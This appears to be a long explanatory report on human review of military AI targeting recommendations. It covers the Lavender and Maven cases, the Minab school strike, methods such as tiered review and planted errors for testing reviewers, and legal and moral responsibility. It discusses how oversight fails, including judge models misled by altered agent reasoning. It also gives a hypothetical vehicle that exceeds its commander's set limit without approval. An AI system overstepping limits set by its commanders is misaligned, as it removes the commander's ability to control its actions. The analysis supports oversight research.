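A headquarters can learn almost nothing from a 99% approval rate about how carefully its officers review recommendations. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An officer who catches 80% of the errors and accepts all the good recommendations approves 984, while an officer who approves everything without reading it approves 1,000. If the system improves until only two recommendations are wrong, the careful officer approves about 998.

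Richard and colleagues go a little too far in arguing that when people approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. An officer who has approved 500 good recommendations in a row still has control if she would stop the first bad one, but the headquarters needs a way to find out whether she would.

Their paper doesn't provide one. It assesses methods for testing the software but not for testing supervision, which would require experiments with people.

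### Why a tested model can be part of an untested team

A staff could check less if tests had shown that the system rarely goes wrong. But Richard and colleagues give several reasons why good test results for a model, or even for a single agent, may not hold for the team that uses it.

Testers can't try every case, so they group similar ones and test a few from each group. An agent might propose moving a maintenance unit between support areas, or moving the main attack's screening unit an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester could easily put them in the same group and try only the first, even though the second could leave the attacking force exposed.

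An agent's memory can also make test results out of date. In another of their scenarios, an agent keeps a picture of nearby ships as one watch officer relieves another. It passes on inferences and actual observations without marking which is which, so a guess from Monday can look like a sighting by Wednesday. Current practice doesn't trigger a new test, because nobody has changed the software.

When several agents share a task, their plans may conflict even if each is sound. For example, the agents planning supply, strikes and reconnaissance may assume different timetables. Staff officers used to notice such conflicts when they talked to one another, but software that combines the plans has replaced those conversations. Tests of the combined system are also hard to interpret. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven of which reported effects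 smaller than the normal variation between runs.

All these scenarios are invented, and Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly inferred the problems from the properties of agents and existing tests. Classified programmes may also have better methods. The argument is still convincing because it rests only on the modest assumption that an agent's behaviour depends on its memory, its tools and the people around it.

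Their solution is to make narrower claims. Developers would test an agent for a stated role under stated conditions, and the test results would expire. Software would also check high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the agent carries them out. It could let an agent move supply trucks freely, for example, but block any order that moves a screening unit until an officer approves it. Developers of self-driving cars already define the roads, speeds and weather for which they have tested a car. A headquarters will find this harder, because the enemy has a strong incentive to push an agent outside its tested conditions.

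A second model could also do some of the checking, and could read all 6,000 solutions. Richard and colleagues cite early evidence that models used as judges need checking too. On the first expert-labeled benchmark for judging agents' work, no model did well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Current models are probably better judges, but one that relies on the agent's own database will share the database's errors.

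### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known report of very short reviews is about Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. It was not a language model. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. According to the investigation, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and officers knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence.

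Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. The content of the reported check is a bigger problem than its length. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who merely shares a militant's name, no matter how long the officer takes.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a November Newsweek article (O'Connor, 2026), reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with help from Palantir's Maven Smart System. After a month the total had reached 13,000.

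There is no reliable public figure for how long people spent reviewing each target in Iran. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't measure review time, because officials had been developing potential targets for several years and had reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Reviewers may have studied some targets for months and barely looked at others. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the windows for review were "exceedingly small".

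The Pentagon has described Maven's contribution mostly in terms of speed. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the department's AI chief told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours", which may refer to a different part of the process. Neither figure shows how much time a person had to look at a target, and the statement gives no error rate and doesn't mention the school in Minab.

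Many of Maven's functions have little to do with language models. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, lists AI-enabled tools for combining intelligence, recognising and tracking objects, comparing courses of action, matching weapons to targets, estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes afterwards. RUSI's researchers consider it unclear how much people oversaw these functions in Iran.

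The public accuracy figures are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures measure image recognition, which may have improved a lot since then. Better recognition would not necessarily have prevented the error that officials describe at Minab, which apparently resulted from outdated information.

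### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while the local prosecutor reported 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media put the total at 182.

The missile was almost certainly American. It was a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war fires. Shalev reports that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. In early July the administration had still not directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026). In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes (Lotz, 2026).

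According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission also rejected the idea that the missile was aimed at a neighbouring military site and missed. Old intelligence could still have been the cause, because someone can aim precisely at a building without knowing that it is now a school. The war crime that the mission named, an indiscriminate attack, also fits that explanation.

Most of the public explanation for the strike comes from officials who spoke anonymously:

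- Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report from March that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible. The strike reportedly relied on outdated targeting data.
- Sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in databases that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two of them said the reason was "expediency", according to Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.
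- The alerts were part of the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which also draws on CNN.
- Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed, as Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises. The cuts affected staff who worked on preventing civilian harm.
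- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. An investigator submitted a report to Central Command in April. Cohen quotes an official who attributed the delay to having to examine failures that went back years. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would be withheld until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

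Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). This could be true even if everything the officials told Bloomberg is accurate, because software that correctly passes on an old record has worked as designed. But outsiders can't assess the denial or the accusation until the Pentagon publishes its evidence.

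The role of Anthropic's Claude is even less clear. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Minab strike is therefore poor evidence about language models in particular.

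It is better evidence about checking. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, told The Intercept (2026) that using old imagery was common, and that the first image is "just the start" for a targeter. If so, the dangerous habit predates Maven. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing practice can make those errors faster.

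If the CNN reports are right, the system produced a warning and senior people chose to go ahead, so the shortage of reviewers explains only part of what happened. More reviewers would have helped only if they had re-verified the site and commanders had listened to them. AI most plausibly contributed by making a very long target list possible, which made each re-verification look like an obstacle. That remains a guess while the findings are secret.

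RUSI's researchers call the strike a human error rather than a machine error. Whatever that distinction implies about blame, it is of limited help for prevention, because the old record, the software that presented it and the people who approved the strike were parts of one process, and a fix to any of them might have saved the school.

### What a hearing in Congress added

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), includes the "erosion of meaningful human control" among the concerns. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

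The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was not a good source of information on how long reviewers had spent on each target or how many targets they had rejected.

The warning also complicates the familiar distinction between AI that supports the "kill chain" and AI that controls it. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that this distinction is what matters. A system that only recommends targets supports the kill chain, but if it recommends more targets than people can check, it controls much of the chain in practice.

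### Limiting the tempo or sorting the targets

The most direct remedy is to strike no faster than the staff can check. With seven reviewers on duty and 30 minutes per target, a headquarters could clear 336 targets a day, and 1,000 would take about three days. This limit is simple and protects against every kind of error the reviewers can find. But it is easy to evade, because a commander who wants 1,000 targets a day can cut the review to ten minutes. The limit would therefore have to include a minimum standard for each review, such as checking a recent image of every site.

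A headquarters can instead spend more of its checking time where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets are close to civilians, 3% of the targets are wrong both in that group and among the other 900, and the staff has 250 hours for checking.

| Method | Time per target near civilians | Time per other target | Wrong targets left near civilians | Wrong targets left elsewhere |
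|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal review | 15 minutes, catching 60% | 15 minutes, catching 60% | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| Tiered review | 60 minutes, catching 90% | 10 minutes, catching 50% | 0.3 | 13.5 |

With these invented catch rates, tiered review leaves slightly more errors in total but only a quarter as many near civilians, so most commanders should probably prefer it.

Minab shows how this sorting could fail. The military reportedly believed the site was a naval base, so software that sorted targets by their database records might have put the school in the group that got ten minutes. The sorting therefore has to use something other than the record it is meant to check. The age of the last image is a good candidate because a computer can read it easily and it doesn't depend on anyone having noticed the school. A current civilian map would be another.

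A warning about old data is weaker than a block. If commanders bypassed the alerts in the target-development platform, they could bypass more alerts like them. Software could instead block a target until somebody has verified the site recently, and let a senior officer override the block only by giving a reason under their own name. This would slow the staff down a lot if half the targets had old images, but the commander would at least know that half the list was unverified before deciding how many targets to strike.

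### Measuring what reviewers miss

A headquarters can plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them, since neither a tempo limit nor tiered review measures this. Airport security similarly uses software that inserts pictures of weapons into luggage X-rays and records whether the screener notices.

Suppose a staff plants 30 errors in a list, and reviewers find 24 of them, or 80%, along with 40 real errors. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, those 40 are also about 80% of the real errors. The list then had about 50 real errors, and about ten remain.

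real errors in the list ≈ real errors found × errors planted ÷ planted errors found

The estimate is rough because catching 24 of 30 planted errors is compatible with a true catch rate between about 63% and 90%, so from four to 24 real errors could remain. The estimate will also be too optimistic if the planted errors are easy to spot, such as a tank depot in the middle of a lake. Some should be old records that look normal, because that kind of error seems to have mattered in Minab.

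Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe and colleagues found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people often overlook things they seldom encounter, which is a serious problem for anyone checking a system that is nearly always right. But a planted target could reach a weapon, so a headquarters should plant errors in exercises or in copies of past lists, and keep them out of live operations unless it is certain that the software will remove them.

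Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation and why. Such a log is easy to keep and can help identify a cause. If 12 of 15 rejections mention old images, the staff knows which data to replace. The log should also record how long each review took, because hundreds of approvals at five seconds each suggest that nobody is reading the recommendations. However, the log contains only the errors people noticed. Officers may also reject sound recommendations to look diligent if their commander grades them on the number of rejections.

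A log and planted errors work best together, because the log explains the errors people catch and the planted errors help estimate how many they miss. If a headquarters could use only one, planted errors would be more informative. A reviewer who approves everything produces an empty log, which could also mean that the system is excellent, but she would catch none of the planted errors.

The results of real strikes should also feed back into the process. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. After Minab, the military completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week, according to Cohen's sources. By early July it had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. But according to the sources, Central Command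 had restricted what investigators learned from interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still striking Iran could have used it.

### When delay costs lives

Checking takes time, and an enemy can use that time to kill people. A missile launcher may fire while a staff spends another half hour checking the target. US leaders argue more broadly for speed. In March, Cooper said that AI tools helped commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". In April, Hegseth told senators that AI offers an advantage in targeting cycles, among other things, and that the United States has to "stay ahead" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

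A rough calculation shows when a check is worth the delay. Suppose a target has a 3% chance of being wrong, a half-hour check catches 80% of errors, and a wrong strike would kill 20 civilians. The check saves 0.03 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.48 lives on average. If a launcher has a 10% chance of firing within that half hour and killing three people, waiting loses 0.3 lives on average, so the staff should check. If the chance of firing is 30%, waiting loses 0.9 lives, so the staff should strike at once. This calculation doesn't settle what is lawful, because the law separately requires attackers to take feasible precautions.

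However, the targets most likely to be mistakes are rarely the ones most likely to move during a check. If a drone has just filmed the launcher, the chance of a mistake may be 0.5%, and the check saves only 0.08 lives on average. A building that nobody has photographed for years might have a 10% chance of being the wrong target. Checking it then saves an average of 1.6 lives, and the building will still be there in half an hour. A staff can therefore act quickly on launchers and spend more time checking buildings without losing much.

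Surprise is the best argument for hitting fixed sites quickly. Once a war begins, the enemy moves commanders and equipment out of known buildings, so a strike on the second day may hit an empty one. This justifies striking many places at once, but not skipping the checks. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, and officials had been collecting targets for years, so analysts could have re-verified the oldest records in January, when a delay would not have left any launcher free to fire.

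The argument for speed also weakens as a war goes on. According to O'Connor, Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory. If he is right, the last few hundred targets on a long list may add little to the chance of winning, while each adds to the errors reviewers have to catch. Leaving them off would then save checking time without delaying any strike that matters.

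## Who is responsible for a decision a model helped to make

Suppose the brigade is holding its bridge and asks a model for a plan to break up a counter-attack. The plan lists 30 targets for the artillery, including a warehouse that the model's map marks as an ammunition store. The map is 14 months old, and displaced families have been living in the warehouse since the spring. The software loads a stored map whenever its link to the division fails. It doesn't show this on the screen, but the developer mentions it on page 40 of the manual. A captain has two hours to check the list, which is four minutes per target, and passes all 30. The brigade commander approves the plan, and the shells kill 11 people.

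Responsibility for these deaths can mean several things. Legal liability concerns whether a court could punish someone or make a government pay compensation. Accountability within the chain of command concerns who has to explain the strike to a superior and could be relieved of command over it. Moral blame depends on what people knew, what they could have done and how carefully they acted. Felt responsibility is how far the people involved see the deaths as their own doing.

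The answers can differ. Under Army doctrine the commander is accountable for the strike whatever she knew, but she may have committed no crime and may deserve little blame. The captain may feel guilty for years about something that no court or superior holds against him.

### What the law asks of a commander

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for some war crimes that their subordinates commit. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) imposes a similar duty. The United States is a party to neither treaty, but in 1946 its Supreme Court let stand a Japanese general's conviction based on command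 responsibility.

The doctrine doesn't fit the warehouse strike well, because a model can't commit a war crime and the commander approved the strike herself. A court would therefore examine her own decision. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, uses "command responsibility" more loosely, to describe what commanders exercise for AI recommendations they neither built nor reviewed.

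The duty to take feasible precautions is more relevant. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and lawyers judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time. Suppose a drone photographed the families six days before the strike and the division has the picture. The brigade couldn't download it with the link down, but if the radio was working, the captain could have called to ask whether anyone had looked at the building recently. That call was probably feasible.

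To meet this duty, an officer needs to know what a recommendation is based on, how old the evidence is, when the system tends to fail, and what a person has confirmed separately. She doesn't need to know how a neural network works. The Cove's article proposes five questions for a legal officer to ask before a strike. The first is whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". The others cover expected harm to civilians, the origin of the data, the national rules of engagement, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.

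These are good questions, but the lawyer in the article's scenario has 30 seconds to advise, or six seconds per question. The staff would need to have most of the answers before the recommendation arrived. They could, for example, attach the date of the latest image to every target. The screen also shows a confidence score of 0.94, but a model can assign that score to what its map shows even when the map is out of date.

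Even if the checking was inadequate, a court would probably not convict the brigade commander. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness, and she honestly believed the warehouse held ammunition. An army can still discipline an officer for negligence, and a state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual committed a crime.

Suing the developer in the United States would be difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims about faulty design. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A lawsuit over the warehouse might depend on whether page 40 of a manual counts as a warning.

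### Why the Pentagon's directive fits poorly

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The weapons need realistic testing, displays that trained operators can understand, clear procedures for switching functions off, and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

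The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. That phrase had never appeared in the department's policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The brigade's software only proposed targets, and a person approved them. If the software counts as a planning tool, the directive doesn't apply, because it covers only weapon systems. If the software counts as part of a weapon system, that system is probably semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from the senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) likewise finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action belongs. The directive's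 requirement for auditable data sources could have exposed the old map, but it may not have applied to the software that used the map.

In 2026 CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed extending the definition to software that commands weapons, but only if the software selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The brigade's planning software would still fall outside the definition because the commander gives approval, however quickly.

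A more useful test would be whether software determines which people and buildings a commander is shown as possible targets. That would cover systems such as Agent Network, the department's project to present commanders with options within seconds. It would also cover a lot of ordinary software, so having three senior officials review all of it would be excessive. The department could apply the requirements on data, displays and testing to these systems and reserve the senior review for weapons.

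The department has had an opportunity to make this change, because on 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The memorandum says that commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable", but that passage concerns censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, and doesn't address who answers for a mistaken strike abroad.

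Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The department would also collect reports of failures and near misses. The records would help an investigator find the old map, and a report of an earlier near miss might have warned the brigade, but neither would have given the captain more than four minutes per target.

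Allied policies use similar language. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, while British policy requires "appropriate human oversight". In September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control in UN talks on autonomous weapons. Just Security notes that the United States deliberately left "appropriate" vague because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. That is reasonable for a policy covering everything from missile defence to guided bombs, but the captain can't use it to judge whether four minutes is enough. In The Cove's coalition scenario, an Australian commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike must also ask whose standard applies, because a partner supplied the model.

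### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may behave in ways neither could have predicted, so neither seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered blaming the programmer, the commander or the machine, but argued that the programmer can't foresee what the machine will learn, the commander doesn't control its choices, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Because he also held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

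With a decision-support system, a person approves each strike, so the gap is less obvious. It can reappear if that person lacks the knowledge or time to judge the advice. The brigade commander had the authority to stop the warehouse strike but didn't know about the map.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, deny that there is an accountability gap, because people make decisions at every stage before a system enters use and so "a chain of responsibility is always present". This is a good answer about accountability, since an army can always name an officer who has to explain what happened, but a weaker one about blame, since many people in the chain may each have done only something slightly wrong. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in 1996. In the warehouse case, the developer hid the map's age, the buyer accepted the software,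 the division let the map get old, the captain rushed and the commander set the deadline.

Error rates provide a better reply to Matthias. Suppose each of the 30 buildings has a 3% chance of having changed use since the map was made. The chance that at least one has changed is then 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Anyone who knew the map's age could have foreseen a mistake of this kind, though nobody in the brigade could have known it would be the warehouse.

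The developer left the date off the screen, so the brigade could not make that calculation, and the buyer should have asked for the date to be included. They therefore share the blame, even though neither had heard of the warehouse. If nobody had measured how often the software used old data, someone can also be held responsible for deciding to field it anyway.

This doesn't close the responsibility gap completely. People could still die even if everyone tested the system properly, checked carefully and accepted only a small, reasonable risk. But the same can happen when all the advisers are human, and people usually call it an accident. A gap specific to models would arise when harm came from a failure that no reasonable test could have revealed. Agents whose memory changes from week to week may produce such cases, but these cases should be much rarer than Sparrow's argument suggests.

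### When the operator takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people may too readily blame the nearest operator when an automated system fails, even if that person had little power to prevent the failure. Blaming the operator protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her concern differs from Sparrow's, which was that there would be nobody to blame.

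*Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022) discusses a civilian example. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive and, the year before, cut the crew from two people to one. The driver had been on her phone, and the car sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

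The driver was at fault, so being in a crumple zone doesn't make an operator innocent. But punishing her didn't address the decision to leave one person alone with a machine that rarely needed help. In the warehouse case, if an inquiry looked no further than the captain's 30 approvals, the next captain would have the same hidden map and the same two hours.

Armies often attribute civilian deaths to "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good people whose organisation puts them in a position where they can't decide well. They may take unfair blame or suffer moral injury, the psychological harm that acting against one's own moral beliefs can cause. She thinks people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, could act on it and were free to decide. Being misinformed excuses them unless they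 caused their own ignorance. By this test, the captain has a partial excuse, and the commander has a weaker one if she could have allowed more time.

Devitt's military example is the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. She presents it as a case where nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that led to it. The case only partly fits Elish's idea, because those disciplined included a general as well as the aircrew and soldiers on the ground.

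Working with AI could also affect operators who receive no blame. Some may become detached and stop seeing the decision as theirs, while others may feel responsible for far more than they controlled. Careful checking can also be distressing, because a reviewer who watches a house for hours gets to know the people in it. One air force study found post-traumatic stress disorder in about 6% of drone pilots, which is common enough for a staff to plan for.

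Devitt suggests using AI to limit how much disturbing material each operator sees, or to spread it across a team. This could make the work more bearable, but it needs great care before a strike, because a filter that removes distressing images might remove one showing a child whose presence should stop the attack. Filtering would be safer when assessing damage afterwards, though somebody still has to look for evidence of a mistake.

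### Whether advice lowers felt responsibility

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025), military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. They worked without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with a more cautious one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

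The result is worrying, though the cadets may have been partly right, since people can reasonably feel that a decision is not entirely theirs when an adviser has influenced it. It would be more serious if the cadets also checked less carefully. An indirect measure of their sense of control rose in the difficult cases, so they don't seem to have become detached from the hardest decisions.

Rank and training may matter too. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* (2020), Caspar and colleagues let participants give another person painful shocks for money, either freely or on orders. Working in a strict hierarchy was associated with a weaker sense of agency even when people chose freely, but trained officers showed a stronger one. The study compared different groups at one time, so it couldn't prove that training caused the difference. Still, the results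 suggest that an army shouldn't assume a captain and a private will react to a model's advice in the same way.

An adviser may affect how responsible people feel whether or not it is a machine. In a civilian experiment, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2019), Kirchkamp and Strobel had people divide money jointly with either another person or a computer. Participants felt about as responsible, and as guilty, with a computer as with a person. Commanders have always had human advisers, so the useful comparison for a headquarters is between a model and a staff officer, but the cadet experiment compared AI advice only with no AI support.

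How people give instructions may matter more. Köbis and colleagues, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), paid people more for reporting higher dice rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but over 84% cheated when they delegated the reporting by giving an AI a general goal, such as making more money. The experiment shows that a vague goal can let people get a result they would not have asked for openly, although it measured honesty about money rather than felt responsibility, and no lives were at stake. A commander who tells an agent to "clear the riverbank quickly" may similarly allow actions she would never explicitly order.

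### Control or command

Meaningful human control requires people to have enough understanding, time and authority to govern what a system does. Hepworth and colleagues list four elements common to definitions of it. Operators must be well informed and trained, they must be able to intervene in time, the system must be reliable and well tested, and there must be a framework for accountability. The brigade had little of this. The captain didn't know about the map and had little chance to find out in four minutes.

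Hepworth and colleagues think the standard requires too much direct supervision. An enemy can jam the link between a person and a machine, and constant oversight slows the machine down, when speed was the reason for using it. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, based on mission command. The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine decides how to do the job. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who wanted commanders to write directives in advance on what a system may do in different situations. Hepworth and colleagues developed their version for robots but argue that it applies to all military AI.

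In the paper's fictional example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle must report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle asks for permission but has no signal, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves it afterwards, and the soldier arrives safely. The paper treats this as a good example of disciplined initiative.

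Suppose the soldier had died during the detour. The commander set a limit, the vehicle exceeded it, and she couldn't have stopped it. A human driver who made the same choice would have to explain it and could face discipline. A machine can't be held accountable in this way, so when a commander delegates authority to one, all the responsibility stays with her and with the people who built and approved it. If the builders and approvers wanted the vehicle to exceed limits when it lost contact, they should have told her before she gave the order.

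Meaningful human command describes more realistically how a headquarters would use agents, since nobody can approve each of their steps. It works as a standard of responsibility only if commanders can understand the limits they set and be confident that the machine will stay within them. These conditions restore most of the requirements of meaningful human control, but at an earlier stage. The brigade commander, for example, could have ordered that no building be added to the fire plan without an image from the past week.

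Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, propose a compromise in which machines would observe and analyse at their own speed under human supervision, while a person would still make the decision. Giving up the human decision would sacrifice accountability for the use of force, which they call an unacceptable exchange. The warehouse case shows the weakness in this plan, because a person made the decision there too, but she lacked something the machine had left out during the analysis.

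Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects any such compromise to fail in a major war. He argues that once AI can match people at every cognitive task, a country that keeps people in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. He may be right about missile defence, where seconds matter, but his argument doesn't cover a strike on a warehouse, which doesn't move. If machines did run the opening battles, responsibility would shift to the people who wrote the machines' instructions, tested the machines and decided to go to war using them. Those people would have less excuse than the captain because they would have had months to think about it.

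Who deserves blame depends heavily on whether the screen shows the map's age. The table compares the version of the warehouse case in which the date is hidden with one in which the commander sees the map's age and approves the plan anyway.

| View | The map's age is hidden | The commander sees it and goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | A conviction is unlikely; the question is whether a further check was feasible | The failure to verify is clearer, and she may have been reckless |
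| Chain of command | The commander answers for the strike, and others for their part in it | She answers for it with a much weaker excuse |
| Responsibility gap | Nobody both knew about the error and could stop it | There is no gap |
| Blame based on foreseeable error rates | Mostly the developer and the buyer | Mostly the commander |
| Moral crumple zone, as a prediction | The captain takes the blame | The captain may still take some for not objecting |
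| Devitt's conditions for blame | The captain and commander are partly excused | The commander is to blame, unless someone forced her hand |
| Meaningful human control | Absent, so those who fielded the system answer for it | She had the knowledge, but perhaps not the time |
| Meaningful human command | The commander and her unit, for the limits they set | The same, with more blame for her |

Displaying the date would therefore make it fairer to hold the commander responsible, as well as helping the captain find mistakes. But a supplier shouldn't be able to escape its own responsibility by putting so many warnings on the screen that nobody reads them.

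### Whether a supplier may set conditions

If developers share responsibility for what their models do, they may want a say in how armed forces use them. Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed this in 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The government ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February, The Cove's article reports. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk.

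The courts have disagreed about this designation. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

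Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. A government may be free to treat a supplier's control over its product as a risk, but not to punish the supplier for its speech. Neither ruling settles how much control a supplier should have.

Under NSPM-11, no company may be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as requiring agencies to end contracts with any AI company that wants to limit how the government uses its products. The text is somewhat narrower. A company could give up any power to switch off its model and still ask for a contract that rules out certain uses.

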